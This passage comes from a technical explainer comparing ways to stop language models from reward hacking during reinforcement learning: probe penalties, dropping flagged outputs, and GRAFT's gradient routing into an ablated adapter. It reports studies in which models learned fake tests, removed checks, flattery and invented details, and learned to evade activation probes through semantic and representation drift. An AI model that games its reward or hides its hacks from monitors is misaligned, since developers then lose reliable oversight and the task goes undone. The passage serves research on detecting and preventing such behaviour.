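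Adapters of equal size are likely to have equal gradients at the start of training, but their gradients may differ later. If hacks come to depend mostly on the forget adapter, G_F exceeds G_R and the doubling overcorrects, so a flagged hack gains slightly more than a missed one. If G_R exceeds G_F, a little of the hidden penalty returns. In exploratory toy runs, the team didn't see a large difference in gradient size between the adapters, so the imbalance was probably modest there.

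The baseline in the second step is less obvious. In ordinary GRPO, the baseline is the average reward of the whole group, and its choice hardly matters because every output updates the same parameters. The retain adapter sees only the unflagged outputs. With a baseline of b, its average update is

q∇U + (U − b)∇q

The second term acts directly on the probability that an output goes unflagged. It disappears only if b equals U, the average reward of the unflagged outputs. GRAFT uses U as its baseline.

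In the banana example, the whole group's average would be 1.01, higher than U because the flagged hacks get higher rewards than the plain answer. The second term would then be negative. Most of the answers used to train the retain adapter would count as below average, so it would learn to make unflagged answers less likely. Since probabilities add up to one, flagged answers would become more likely, even though the adapter never learns from them directly. If flagged outputs got lower rewards than the others, the second term would be positive and the adapter would learn to avoid the flag. Ward and colleagues describe the problem as advantages that are negative on average, and they found that it made the model less stable with only the retain adapter.

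The correction is only approximate, because an unflagged output's baseline includes its own reward and a flagged output's does not. In a group with n unflagged outputs, this reduces the average push on each of them to 1 − 1/n of its full size. That is 94% for n = 16, 50% for n = 2, and zero when only one output is unflagged. Among hacks, this slightly favours the flagged ones, which is the opposite of evasion pressure.

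Finally, the Adam optimizer would undo the weights of 0 and 2, because it divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of how large its gradients have been. If, over a long stretch of training, flagged outputs supply 90% of the gradient and unflagged outputs 10%, always in the same direction, the retain adapter receives a tenth of the usual gradient, and Adam scales it up tenfold. The forget adapter receives 0.1 + 2 × 0.9 = 1.9 times the usual gradient, and Adam scales it down by a factor of 1.9.

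For the same amount of original gradient, an unflagged output would now push the retain adapter by 10 and the forget adapter by about 0.5. A flagged output would push only the forget adapter, by about 1.1. An unflagged output would therefore have about ten times the influence of a flagged one with the same reward.

GRAFT avoids this by computing the divisor from a different gradient. If g is the gradient after routing and ḡ the gradient that the adapter would have received without it, then

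step ∝ (running average of g) / √(running average of ḡ²)

Both adapters now divide by the same full-sized gradient. In the example, an unflagged output pushes each adapter by 1 and a flagged output pushes the forget adapter by 2, so the totals match again. (The calculation assumes steady gradients. With real, noisy ones the distortion would be smaller or larger from one parameter to the next.)

### What the retain adapter still learns

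These corrections protect the balance in the full model. They do much less for the retain adapter, whose column in the table is the same as screening's. Whenever the full model outputs "indeed", the trainer pushes the retain adapter towards "indeed" with an advantage of 0.098. Ablation can't reverse this, because it deletes only the forget adapter. Routing removes the preference for undetected hacks from the model that generates the outputs, but it does not by itself protect the parameters the developer keeps.

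The two methods treat those parameters slightly differently. GRAFT divides by the standard deviation of the whole group, including flagged outputs, so in the banana example the retain adapter's signal is about half as large as under screening, with the same signs and proportions. The version of screening that Wong and colleagues tested still applies a KL term to flagged outputs, which holds the model close to its starting point, but GRAFT masks the retain adapter's whole gradient, including any KL term.

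Both methods also lose data. Wong and colleagues note that heavy screening leaves some groups with too few outputs to compare, which effectively shrinks the training batch. Under routing, the forget adapter still learns from the flagged outputs, but the retain adapter loses as much data as it would under screening.

Screening and routing differ more in which outputs the model writes next. With screening, the same parameters both learn and write, so if the model learns to hack with "indeed", the next batch contains more of that hack and training reinforces it again. With routing, the full model writes the outputs, and training doesn't push it to give up "actually". Flagged hacks keep appearing and may become more common, so the developer keeps seeing alarms. The forget adapter is also on while the trainer computes the retain adapter's gradient. The absorption hypothesis is that the forget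 adapter will take up most of what there is to learn about hacking in general. In Ward and colleagues' main experiments, ablating that adapter removed most hacks, including kinds that the monitor never flagged.

The anchor outputs are few, but they matter because they are the only ones generated with the retain adapter and without the forget adapter. For Qwen3-8B, there were 64 of them for every 1,024 ordinary outputs. They came from a separate set of programming problems, and their reward did not depend on the monitor.

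In the main toy experiments, the flag did enter the reward. The team had trouble designing a separate anchor task that was different enough from the original and still useful for such a small model, so they used the original task and subtracted 2 from the reward of any flagged anchor output. Anchor outputs made up a fifth of all outputs in those runs. On these, the trainer applied an ordinary penalty to the parameters that the developer keeps, which created the same incentive to choose "indeed" over "actually". Ward and colleagues point out that the method would become standard training with a penalty if all outputs were anchor outputs. The toy runs therefore test routing combined with a smaller amount of penalty, while the Qwen3-8B runs keep the flag out of the reward.

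## What happened when a real probe was used to penalize outputs or to drop them?

None of the routing experiments described so far used a probe. Wong and colleagues used real probes, which read the activations of the model in training, to compare penalties with screening. They didn't test routing, but screening is the most similar method in their study because both keep flagged outputs from updating the parameters that the developer deploys.

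Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in three environments with flawed rewards: the coding environment described earlier, one where the model answers patients' medical questions, and one where it writes short biographies. Most of the detailed comparisons come from the coding environment. Each experiment had ten runs with different seeds, which set the random choices in a run, mainly the order of the training problems. They counted a run as hacked if hacks came to outnumber correct answers, or if correct answers became less than half as common as before training.

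The main coding probe was trained on general examples of deception, such as flattery and deliberate underperformance, and not on fake tests. It was therefore an out-of-domain probe, which is what a developer would need before knowing what the hack will look like. It read layer 22 of the model's 36. On a labelled set of coding answers, it scored a random hack above a random non-hack 84% of the time.

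### Evasion under a penalty

Wong and colleagues first used this probe to penalize outputs whose score crossed a threshold, with a penalty as large as the reward for a correct solution. Most runs still ended in reward hacking, and the trained models solved slightly fewer problems than the original model.

Hacking could have started without any evasion, because the probe catches only about half of all hacks at the default threshold. By the earlier calculation, hacking then earns more reward on average than honest work, even if the model never learns which hacks the probe misses.

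But the model did learn to evade the probe, and Wong and colleagues found that two kinds of evasion appeared in the same order in all runs with a probe penalty. Semantic evasion came first, as the model began using hacks that the probe already misclassified. Representation evasion began only after hacking had become dominant. Both appeared within the first 200 steps. A developer who checked only the final model would find both kinds but couldn't tell which came first.

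This order likely arises because, once nearly every answer is a hack, the probe's flags account for almost all of the remaining differences in reward. Suppose all 16 answers in a group are successful hacks and the probe flags eight of them. The flagged hacks get a reward of 0.5 and the missed ones 3.5, so their advantages are −1 and +1. This update depends only on which hacks the probe flagged. Earlier in training, much of the signal would have come from the difference between correct and wrong answers to the programming problem.

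The average drift in these runs was −0.24 (95% confidence interval −0.37 to −0.12). A drift of this size would lower a hack's score from 0.60 to 0.36, below the default threshold of 0.48.

Wong and colleagues checked how far the drift spread by using probes at four other layers, which played no part in the penalty. Drift was strong at layer 22, weaker at layer 18 and absent at layer 9, while scores rose slightly at layers 27 and 35. The model had therefore not removed all signs of deception from its activations. A developer with a probe at a later layer that was not used in the penalty might still have caught these hacks, although nobody selected the extra probes for that purpose and the result comes from one small model.

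### Does the penalty itself cause the drift?

Training changes activations for many reasons, so drift in a penalized run doesn't prove that the penalty caused it. Two of Wong and colleagues' results are relevant because they show drift where hacking never became dominant.

The first involves an in-domain probe trained on hacks from three unmonitored coding runs. They repeated those three runs with the new probe as a penalty and added seven runs with new seeds. The penalty suppressed hacking on both the old and new seeds. Drift was 0.0 on the repeated seeds but −0.32 (confidence interval −0.36 to −0.27) on the new ones, at least as large as with the out-of-domain probe. The new runs looked successful from their outputs alone, but the probe was becoming less reliable.

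Wong and colleagues conclude that a probe must match a run very closely to prevent representation evasion completely. They consider this impractical for most large training runs, since a developer would have to train once to build the probe and again to use it. It is unclear why a new order of problems matters so much. These runs also used an easier set of problems, which partly overlapped with the problems used to produce the probe's training data.

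The second result comes from a single run with the out-of-domain probe at its loosest threshold. At the start, the probe flagged about 60% of the answers, all false positives because the model wasn't hacking. Over 400 steps the flagged share fell to nearly zero, with a drift of about −0.2, and the model still never used the hack. Wong and colleagues then tested the probe on a separate collection of hacks. It caught 89% of them on the original model but only 48% on the trained one. If the model had discovered the hack later, the probe would probably have missed about half of the cases.

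A researcher who had worked on *The Obfuscation Atlas* offered another explanation on LessWrong, which is that training on hacks changes how the model represents hacking, so that hacking no longer registers as deceptive. The researcher measured drift on a fixed set of hacks and gave the models a 20-question quiz on whether overriding an evaluation is acceptable. The original model said it was in 6 answers.

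| Training | Drift at layer 22 | Quiz answers endorsing the override |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no probe | −0.17 | 10 of 20 |
| Reinforcement learning, probe penalty | −0.25 | 14 of 20 |
| Imitation of hacks from the penalized models | −0.27 | 12 of 20 |
| Imitation of sneaky hacks that the original model wrote on request | −0.13 | 10 of 20 |

About two thirds of the penalized model's drift also appeared without a probe. Training a model to imitate the penalized models' texts, with no reward or probe, reproduced all of the drift. The penalty may act mostly through the text, by selecting sneakier hacks that change the activations as the model learns to write them. This is a version of the indirect route described earlier. The researcher also found a large shift at layer 27, which no probe monitored, in runs without a penalty and in the imitation experiments.

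This explanation fits the hacking runs well, but it doesn't explain why probe scores also fell in the run with the loose threshold, where the model had no hacks to learn from. False alarms are the more likely cause there, because honest answers with lower probe scores earned more reward. Replacing the penalty with routing would remove the pressure from false alarms, but a model that still learns to hack could still change its activations.

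### How much of the reward comes from the probe

Wong and colleagues wanted to know whether a stronger penalty stops more hacking or only teaches more evasion. They measured its strength as monitor reward dominance, the average size of the penalty relative to the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps:

dominance = average of |penalty| / (|format reward| + |correctness reward|)

The format reward is the 0.5 for code that compiles. The model rarely hacks in these first steps, so nearly all of the penalty falls on answers that the probe flags by mistake. Dominance therefore largely measures how much false alarms penalize ordinary answers.

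At the start of training, the average answer earns up to 0.5 for compiling and 0.6 for correctness. With a penalty of 3.0 and the false positive rates given earlier, a rough calculation puts dominance at about 0.02 at the strictest threshold, 0.26 at the default and 1.1 at the loosest. At the loosest threshold, the penalty removes about as much reward as the task provides, even before the model starts hacking.

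Wong and colleagues varied the threshold, the weight of the penalty (half, equal to, or twice the correctness reward) and the form of the penalty. They treated screening as the form that gives the model the least information about the probe.

Higher dominance correlated with less hacking (r = −0.65) and with more negative drift (r = −0.24). Both correlations are statistically significant, but dominance accounts for only about 6% of the variation in drift, so a developer couldn't use it to predict how far the probe will degrade in a particular run. The two correlations also aren't directly comparable, because the one for hacking appears to use configurations averaged over seeds, while the one for drift uses single runs, which are noisier. The evidence that strong penalties suppress hacking is therefore much firmer than the evidence that they cause drift.

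Weak penalties did not stop hacking. With a low penalty weight or a strict threshold, the model learned the hack despite occasional penalties and didn't need to evade the probe first.

Some runs collapsed when the penalty was strong, including 40% of those with a progressive penalty at twice the correctness reward. A progressive penalty lowers the reward for almost every answer, and at this weight the average penalty was close to the reward for a correct solution, which left little signal about correctness. In one such run, nearly all the flagged answers were false alarms. A few worthless answers, such as a function that returned its input, got very low probe scores and so received more reward than other wrong answers. Training made them more common until the model no longer solved any problems.

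Wong and colleagues count such a collapse as a way of hacking the monitor. The average drift in the runs that collapsed against a probe was −0.62, more than twice the usual figure. Collapse was rare: it happened in 12 of 670 runs, and two of those 12 came from experiments with a different reward for correctness. But the collapsed runs show that a model can evade a probe without gaining anything on the task. When most of the penalty comes from false alarms, writing nothing useful can be the easiest way to avoid it.

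### What changed when flagged outputs were dropped

With screening, the probe showed no representation drift, so screening prevented representation evasion. Hacking still emerged through semantic evasion, that is, through hacks that the probe had misclassified from the start.

The group of 16 successful hacks suggests why. Screening drops the eight flagged hacks, and the other eight all earn 3.5, so their advantages are zero. The penalty produced its purest signal about the probe in this group, whereas screening produces none. In mixed groups, screening still favours a missed hack over a flagged one, as in the earlier table, so drift could still have occurred.

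It may also be a little less impressive than it looks, because scores can't fall below zero. A hack that already scores 0.1 on the original model can drop by at most 0.1, so if the screened models mostly wrote such hacks, there was little drift to find. But the penalized models had also moved to hacks the probe missed, and their scores still fell afterwards, so there was probably some room for drift. A fixed set of hacks, like the one in the LessWrong experiments, would give a cleaner test.

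A more accurate monitor doesn't necessarily make screening work. Wong and colleagues also screened with the true labels, so no hack contributed to the reward-driven update, and four of the ten runs still ended in reward hacking. They label an answer as a hack only if it replaces the tests and fails the real ones. An answer that contains a fake test but also solves the problem keeps its full reward, so training reinforces the fake test along with the solution. In one of these runs, such near-hacks and failed attempts at hacking eventually made up most of the answers that weren't screened out. A penalty would at least have discouraged the fake tests in the full hacks, and some of that effect would have carried over to the near-hacks.

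Screening also didn't help when a language model judge replaced the probe. So the advantage of screening over a penalty is specific to probes, and screening helps more with keeping the probe readable than with stopping the hack.

### Medical advice and biographies

Wong and colleagues then applied what they had learned to the other two environments. For probes, they lowered the threshold, replaced some hard problems with easier ones and used screening instead of a penalty.

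In the medical environment, each question ends with the patient's own suggestion, which is wrong half the time. An answer earns 1.0 if it agrees with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 if it is wrong but agrees with the patient. The hack is to agree with the patient's mistake. The original penalty, based on a probe for flattery, didn't reduce hacking. The improved version cut hacking by 22.4 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, to the level of a model trained without the reward flaw. Performance fell by only 1.2 points. Each change contributed, including the switch to screening.

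The probe was poor. On labelled answers, it scored a hack above a non-hack only 65% of the time. At the stricter threshold it caught 18% of hacks and flagged 10% of non-hacks, while at the lower one it caught 75% and flagged 48%. By these figures, screening at the lower threshold roughly halves the odds that an answer left in training is a hack, while screening at the stricter one would reduce them by less than a tenth. Screening at the lower threshold also removes about half of the non-hacks. The model could still learn from the remaining answers here, but it might not in a task where good answers are rare.

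Results were much worse on biographies. The reward adds up scores for factual accuracy, detail and quality, and its flaw is that detail counts double, so the model learns to pad its text with invented dates, places and awards. A penalty from a hallucination probe had no effect, and the improved version reduced hacking by only about 9 points. Average accuracy, the share of claims that a checker could confirm, was 0.11, the same as without a monitor. A model trained without the flaw reached 0.49. Adding screening and easier data made the results slightly worse. An improved language model judge, by contrast, reduced hacking by 86 points and fully suppressed it.

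The weak point was again the hacks that the probe missed. It caught 68% of the hacks in its own data but only about 30% of those that emerged in training. With screening, the other 70% or so still earned full reward, and training did not discourage the hacks that the probe did catch. The difference between the two environments suggests that screening works only as well as the probe recognizes the hack that training produces.

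These mixed results replace a stronger claim in an abstract for the ICML 2026 conference, where Wong and colleagues reported that better designs reduced hacking from 70–100% to 0%. In the November version, they claim a return to pre-training levels for only some interventions. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an abstract for ICLR 2026, reports that the best interventions brought no significant increase in hacking. It covers only the coding and medical environments and predates the biographies, where the probe failed.

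### Two experiments in which the penalty worked

Wong's group had published a first benchmark of the coding environment in December 2025, in which the penalty worked better than screening. None of the three runs with a probe penalty ended in reward hacking, and none produced more than three hacks in total. When the same probe was used to screen outputs instead, one of three runs ended in reward hacking. The probe was only about 80% accurate during training, yet its penalty also worked better than a penalty based on true labels with a random 10% flipped, under which one of three runs ended in reward hacking.

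The most important difference from the later study is probably the probe's training data. The benchmark trained its probe on fake tests and two related hacks, which models had produced after training in the same kind of environment. It was a logistic probe at layer 34, and it scored hacks above other answers 99% of the time. It therefore resembles the later study's in-domain probe, which also suppressed hacking. The benchmark's runs were shorter, at 200 steps, but this matters less because both kinds of evasion appeared within 200 steps in the later study.

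The clean runs may also be partly due to chance. If half of all such runs ended in hacking, three out of three would still be clean one time in eight. The difference between no hacked runs and one is too small to rank the two methods. The benchmark also didn't measure representation drift, so its clean runs may have included the kind of change that the in-domain probe later showed on new seeds.

In the screened run that failed, the probe flagged more than half of the outputs as its accuracy fell, which shrank the training batch. Correct solutions were rare, so the few hacks the probe missed made up a large part of what the model still learned from.

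A second laboratory has reported success with a probe penalty. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on a number game. The model must use arithmetic to reach a target number, and it is given an interval that contains the target. A second file holds the target, but the instructions forbid opening it. The model can still earn full reward honestly, because the target is always the lowest number in the interval.

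Without a monitor, the share of attempts that opened the forbidden file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. A penalty based on a random direction in the activations did not change this. With a penalty based on a probe for forbidden actions, the model almost stopped opening the file and honestly solved 96–98% of the problems by the end. It also rarely cheated on chess puzzles that it had not trained on and that came with a similar forbidden file.

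Fel and colleagues then tested the original probe by running a fixed set of texts through the trained models. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on forbidden and permitted actions, was 0.98 before training. It fell to 0.87–0.90 after training with a reward penalty and to 0.57 when gradients passed through the probe. One version of the reward penalty scored outputs on a separate frozen model, so changes to the trained model's activations couldn't increase the reward. Accuracy fell to the same range in that version, so much of the smaller decline probably came from training in general. A newly fitted linear probe reached 0.97–0.98 in every case, so the activations still contained the information even where the original probe failed.

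| | December 2025 benchmark | Wong and colleagues, main coding probe | Fel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's training data | Similar hacks | General deception | Forbidden and permitted actions in the same task |
| Runs per method | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Penalty | No run hacked | Most runs hacked | Cheating nearly eliminated |
| Probe after the penalty | Drift not measured | Drift of −0.24 | Balanced accuracy of 0.87–0.90, from 0.98 |
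| Dropping outputs | 1 run hacked | No drift, but hacking continued | 2 runs cheated, with exact labels |

The number game is an easier case for a penalty. Opening a file is a single, clearly marked action, and the probe was trained on the activations at that point, whereas a fake test can take many forms. The honest strategy in the number game also soon earned nearly full reward, while Qwen3-4B was solving only about a third of its problems when hacking began to rise sharply. A reward penalty therefore doesn't always lead to representation evasion. Evasion seems more likely when the probe is poorly matched to the hack and honest work earns little reward.

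In the same experiments, dropping every attempt that opened the file stopped the model from learning the behaviour in only one of three runs. The labels were exact, so a blind spot in a monitor can't explain the failures. Dropping bad examples using the true labels in the coding environment was also unreliable.

### How far the screening results apply to routing

Routing should keep some of screening's benefits. In the group of 16 successful hacks, the flagged and unflagged ones all earned 3.5. Routing takes its baseline from the unflagged ones, so every advantage is zero in both adapters, and a group like this no longer teaches the model anything about the probe. Routing also removes the penalties on honest work that caused the drift in the run with the loose threshold.

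The absence of drift under screening is harder to extend to routing. Screening keeps the reward from reinforcing flagged hacks anywhere in the model, but under routing the model that writes the outputs still learns those hacks through the forget adapter. That makes it closer to the unmonitored model in the LessWrong experiments, whose drift was −0.17. Routing could therefore change the activations that a probe reads even though it doesn't reward fooling the probe.

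The retain adapter and a screened model both learn from unflagged outputs, including near-hacks like those that made screening with true labels fail. Screening has no forget adapter, so if routing does better, the reason must be absorption. The monitors that Ward and colleagues used in the GRAFT paper don't read activations, so their experiments can test whether routing still works when a monitor misses some hacks, but not whether a probe still works after routing.

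## Does routing beat a penalty when the detector has blind spots?

In the two GRAFT experiments by Ward and colleagues that use reinforcement learning, the monitor is a programmed rule that checks the model's text. The third experiment uses labels on a fixed set of examples in place of a monitor, so none of the three involves a monitor that reads activations.

Fixed rules make the comparison easier to interpret. In the main runs, each rule always flags some kinds of hack and never flags others, so the team knew exactly which kinds it would miss and could count how often a model used them.

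### A number game with an editable test

The first experiment trained Qwen3-8B on Countdown-Code, an environment that Khalifa and colleagues published in 2026. The model receives a few integers and must write an arithmetic expression that uses each one once and equals a given target. For 44, 19 and 35 and a target of 98, the answer is 44 + 19 + 35. The prompt includes a solution file and a test file, and the model returns edited versions of both. It earns full reward if its edited solution passes its edited test.

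This allows three kinds of hack. The model can replace the test with a trivial one that always passes, remove the check on how often it uses each integer, or change the numbers in the solution file and solve an easier problem. The monitor flags every trivial test but misses the other two hacks. To measure honest success, the team also ran the solutions through a test that the model couldn't edit.

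Before reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned the model on example solutions, following the environment's original procedure, so that all runs would explore hacking more consistently. The model then hacked on 4.7% of outputs. Trivial tests made up 2.0 percentage points of that, removed checks 1.6 and substituted problems 0.8. The monitor therefore caught a little over 40% of hacks at the start. In a batch of 1,024 outputs, about 20 would contain a trivial test and about 16 a removed check, so training could reinforce either hack from the first step.

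The team compared GRAFT with the penalty and with two methods that don't use a monitor during training. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction that requests or permits the hack, then removes it after training, in the hope that the model will hack only when it sees the instruction. Preventative steering adds a vector pointing from ordinary outputs towards hacks to the model's activations, and also removes it after training.

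The experiment also included two controls. One trained the model only on the anchor environment, the separate programming problems whose reward has no flaw to exploit. The other was GRAFT without routing, in which flags had no effect and every ordinary output updated both adapters. The team still ablated the forget adapter at the end.

| Training | Seeds | Hacked outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 4.7% |
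| No intervention | 3 | Most outputs |
| Penalty | 3 | About 26% with the check removed |
| GRAFT without routing | 3 | About 22% |
| GRAFT | 8 | 1.6% |
| GRAFT without anchor outputs | 3 | 0.4% |

The penalty eliminated trivial tests, but the share of outputs with a removed check rose from 1.6% to about 26%. Other penalty sizes gave qualitatively similar results. The monitor never flags a removed check, so that hack earns full reward however large the penalty is. This is the situation in Baum's analysis where breaking the rules still brings a net gain after penalties.

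With both adapters on, the GRAFT model used trivial tests in up to 38% of outputs, and the monitor kept flagging them. Ablating the forget adapter reduced hacking of all kinds to 1.6% (standard error 0.4 points). The kinds of hacking that the monitor misses never rose above their starting rates.

GRAFT without routing is the most informative comparison because it uses the same adapters and learning rate, and has the same adapter deleted at the end. It still hacked on about 22% of outputs, so adding and deleting parameters can't explain GRAFT's low hacking rate, which must be due to the flags.

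The comparison with the penalty is slightly less well controlled, because the team tuned the learning rate separately for the two methods and the penalty runs used a rate three times as high as GRAFT's. Slower learning could explain part of GRAFT's advantage, but probably not most of it, since the unrouted runs used GRAFT's lower rate and hacked almost as often as the penalized runs.

A more important limit of this experiment is that the full model stuck to trivial tests and rarely used the hacks that the monitor misses, so the retain adapter had few missed hacks to learn from. The runs are good evidence that routing doesn't drive a model into the monitor's blind spot, but weaker evidence about what the retain adapter would learn from a model that already relied on those hacks.

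GRAFT also improved the model at the intended task. On a version of the game without the editable files, where hacking is impossible, the trained model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points above the starting model's. Elsewhere, the paper reports a larger gain in "task performance", from 60.2 to 79.2 (or 77.8 without anchor outputs), but it doesn't define that measure, so the 16 points are the safer figure for honest ability. Training on the anchor environment alone improved performance on the game only slightly, so most of the gain must have come from playing the game itself.

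With no intervention, two of the three training runs collapsed, and the average solve rate on the clean version of the game fell far below the starting model's.

### When only half the prompts allow hacking

Every prompt in the main experiment allows all three hacks. In a second version, half the prompts state that the test file is read-only, and the reward ignores changes to the test or the numbers. The model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart, so it can hack on one kind and still practise honest arithmetic on the other.

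This helped the alternatives to GRAFT. All methods ended with roughly the same solve rate on the clean version of the game. Inoculation prompting also matched GRAFT on hacking, but GRAFT still did better than the penalty and the remaining methods.

The result matters because large training runs usually mix many tasks, many of which have no known flaw. In such runs, a developer may get the same benefit from a sentence in the prompt as from a second set of parameters. Inoculation prompting may even have been at a disadvantage in the main experiment, because the team didn't separately tune a learning rate for it.

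This approach still requires a suitable sentence. The team tried several and reported the strongest. Some told the model to replace the test with a trivial one, while others permitted any way of passing it. The monitor helped identify candidate prompts before training. A developer who doesn't yet know what the hack looks like would have to use the more general wordings.

### Which model would the developer deploy?

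A developer in this position can't see the true hacking rate. They see how often the model passes its own tests and how often the monitor raises an alarm. Ward and colleagues simulated the choice with a simple score:

score = training reward − 2 × rate of flagged hacks

They applied the score to every run except the GRAFT runs. The best-scoring model was a penalized model that hacked on 28% of its outputs.

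The score makes this kind of mistake likely. Suppose one model solves 80% of problems honestly and never hacks, while another solves 60% honestly and uses an undetected hack on 28%. If a passed test counts as 1, their scores are 0.80 and 0.88, so the developer deploys the second model. A model that uses flagged hacks loses two points for every one it gains, so the score works well except against hacks the detector misses.

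Choosing among finished models therefore creates evasion pressure, because it favours missed hacks over flagged ones even if no single training run did. Routing can't prevent this, because the choice happens after training. The exercise also doesn't show that the developer would have picked a GRAFT model if one had been available. With the invented numbers above, the developer would pick the penalized model over an honest GRAFT model.

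For the main comparison, the team similarly picked the penalty size that gave high reward and few flagged hacks, as a real developer would. This may have favoured a size with more undetected hacking, but results were similar at other sizes, which suggests that the effect was small.

### Other coding tasks

A model that learns to hack in one environment may also hack in others, so the team tested the trained models on hackable versions of LeetCode problems and HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems. Both used the same two-file format as the number game. The table gives totals across the different kinds of hack.

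| Model | HumanEval | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1% | 12% |
| No intervention | 29% | 63% |
| Penalty | 7% | 39% |
| GRAFT without routing | 3% | 24% |
| GRAFT before ablation | 9% | 40% |
| GRAFT after ablation | 1% | 10% |
| Anchor environment only | 1% | 9% |

On LeetCode, the penalized model hacked about as often as the GRAFT model did before ablation. Ablation returned the GRAFT model to roughly its starting rate. Most LeetCode hacks consisted of writing the visible test's expected answers into the solution, which isn't possible in the number game. The forget adapter apparently learned something broader than replacing a test.

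This comparison favours GRAFT somewhat, because its anchor outputs came from honest practice on LeetCode problems and the penalized model had no such practice. But GRAFT without routing hacked on 24% of LeetCode outputs, so practice alone doesn't explain the result. The penalty figure is also imprecise, since with only three runs, the penalized model's rate of hard-coded answers alone has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

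The transfer depended heavily on the prompt format. The team also tested five formats that were less similar to the training prompts. In four of them, the GRAFT model's hacking rate before ablation stayed within about 2 points of the starting model's, so there was little for ablation to remove.

### Six toy environments

The second experiment used SmolLM2-135M, a model about one sixtieth the size of Qwen3-8B, in six small environments, including the question-answering task with the banana. Each environment has an intended task, a flawed reward and a rule that detects only some of the resulting hacks.

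| Task | What earns unearned reward | What the rule misses | Hacking before training (missed kinds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a phrase once | Extra repetitions | Repetitions with words between them | 0.3% (0.2%) |
| Add two numbers | Intensifying words | "Actually", "exactly", "quite" | 14.7% (2.8%) |
| Sort a list | Copying the unsorted list | Copies with commas or other text between entries | 4.7% (3.3%) |
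| Answer questions about objects | Intensifying words | "Indeed" | 8.0% (6.4%) |
| Answer questions about cities | Intensifying words | "Actually", "exactly", "quite" | 3.7% (1.5%) |
| Answer in a given tone | Flattering words | All of them except "beautiful" | 3.0% (2.0%) |

The rules caught between about 20% of the initial hacks (in the questions about objects) and about 80% (in the addition task). On half of all prompts, hacking earns no reward, and the model can learn to recognize those prompts. In the addition task, for example, hacking is possible only when the sum is above 1,000.

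Ward and colleagues ran three seeds per method in each environment. They chose a penalty of 2, 5 or 10 for each environment, again using only what a developer could observe. Without an intervention, the models learned both hacks the rule flagged and hacks it missed. Under a penalty they still hacked, but almost only in ways the rule missed. Screening had the same result, even though it only drops flagged outputs and doesn't punish them.

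With both adapters on, the routed models hacked too, but they didn't learn to avoid the flagged forms. This is the most direct experimental support for the earlier calculation, in which the full model gains nothing by switching from "actually" to "indeed". After ablation, the GRAFT models hacked less than models trained with any other method. They were still better at the intended tasks than before training, though often worse than penalized models.

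Throughout training in some environments, the full model kept writing hacks that the detector missed. The retain adapter received updates from these hacks, yet the deployed model rarely hacked. These runs are therefore a harder test of how routing handles blind spots than the number game was, at least for a very small model.

The penalty on flagged anchor outputs in the toy runs could help explain why the deployed models avoided flagged hacks. It probably doesn't explain the lack of hacks the detector missed, since models trained with a penalty on every output still produced many of them.

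In another test, the anchor outputs came only from prompts where hacking is impossible. The deployed GRAFT models then didn't hack at all, even with 16 ordinary outputs for every anchor output. Penalized models still hacked in five of the six environments when half of their outputs came from the same safe prompts. The GRAFT models also improved at the intended tasks, but this may have come from practice on the safe prompts, which often improved performance by itself.

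In some environments, the deployed model's hacking rate fell only after the full model's reward had stopped rising. Training ran long enough for both to settle. A developer who stopped training as soon as the reward levelled off might ablate the forget adapter too early and deploy a model that still hacks.

The results also depend on which hacks the detector misses. With the flagged and missed words swapped in the addition task, the GRAFT model hacked about 60% of the time.

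### Learning from transcripts of agents

The third experiment used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and longer tasks in which an agent works at the command line. It drew on Terminal Wrench, a dataset of 331 tasks with exploitable grading, together with transcripts of frontier models working on them. The team trained on 232 tasks and kept 99 for testing.

The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a fixed set of transcripts. This kind of training has no reward to subtract a penalty from, so the experiment can't compare routing with a reward penalty. The closest substitute was gradient ascent, which reverses the update on labelled hacks, making them less likely.

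Half the training transcripts contained hacks, and the team labelled a random 20% of those, so every 100 transcripts included 10 labelled hacks and 40 unlabelled ones. Dropping the labelled hacks would leave 90 transcripts, about 44% of them hacks. Routing let the labelled hacks update only the forget adapter. Nearly all the other transcripts, including the 40 unlabelled hacks, updated both adapters.

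The largest differences appeared when a prompt told the model to look for weaknesses in the grading instead of solving the task as intended. The untrained model hacked on about 30% of the 99 tasks. Perfect screening, which dropped every hack from the training data, gave about the same rate. GRAFT hacked on none of the tasks, compared with about 80% for GRAFT without routing. GRAFT also solved as many tasks honestly as perfect screening did.

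Perfect screening prevents a model from learning new hacks but leaves its existing willingness to hack in place. GRAFT also removed that willingness, at least under this prompt. Ward and colleagues note that this may not be desirable, because a model that doesn't hack even when told to is ignoring the user's instructions. Someone who wanted to use the model to check a grader for flaws would get honest solutions instead.

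Without the prompt, routing had no clear advantage. Hacking rates were below about 5% for nearly every method, including gradient ascent and GRAFT without routing. Rates were higher only when training used no intervention or dropped just the labelled hacks. GRAFT also led to more tasks being solved honestly without routing than with it.

With the hacking prompt, each model attempted each task once. Zero hacks in 99 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3% for that model, so the choice of test tasks can't explain the gap to 30%. Each method had only one training seed, though, so a second training run might give a different result.

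This experiment doesn't contain a blind spot either, because the team chose the labelled hacks at random. The unlabelled hacks were of the same kinds as the labelled ones, which probably made it easier for the forget adapter to cover both. Random misses are also easier for penalties to handle than blind spots are, as Wong and colleagues found with their simulated monitors.

### How often do penalties fail this way?

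Ward and colleagues deliberately chose environments where a penalty leads to undetected hacking, and adjusted the toy ones until it did. They didn't adjust the split between flagged and missed hacks to favour GRAFT. Their experiments therefore test whether routing can avoid this failure where it occurs, but don't estimate how often it occurs in practice.

Other studies have had mixed results with penalties. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, models penalized using a probe or a language-model judge also ended up hacking the reward. Those penalized using the judge were only slightly better at the task after training than before, and much worse than models trained without the flaw in the reward. But penalties worked in Fel and colleagues' number game and with the best detector in *HACKTRACE*.

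The rules in the GRAFT experiments are also an extreme case, because they never catch the hacks in their blind spot. Suppose a hack earns 1, an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average, and the monitor catches a share r of one kind of hack. With a penalty of size λ, that hack earns

1 − λr

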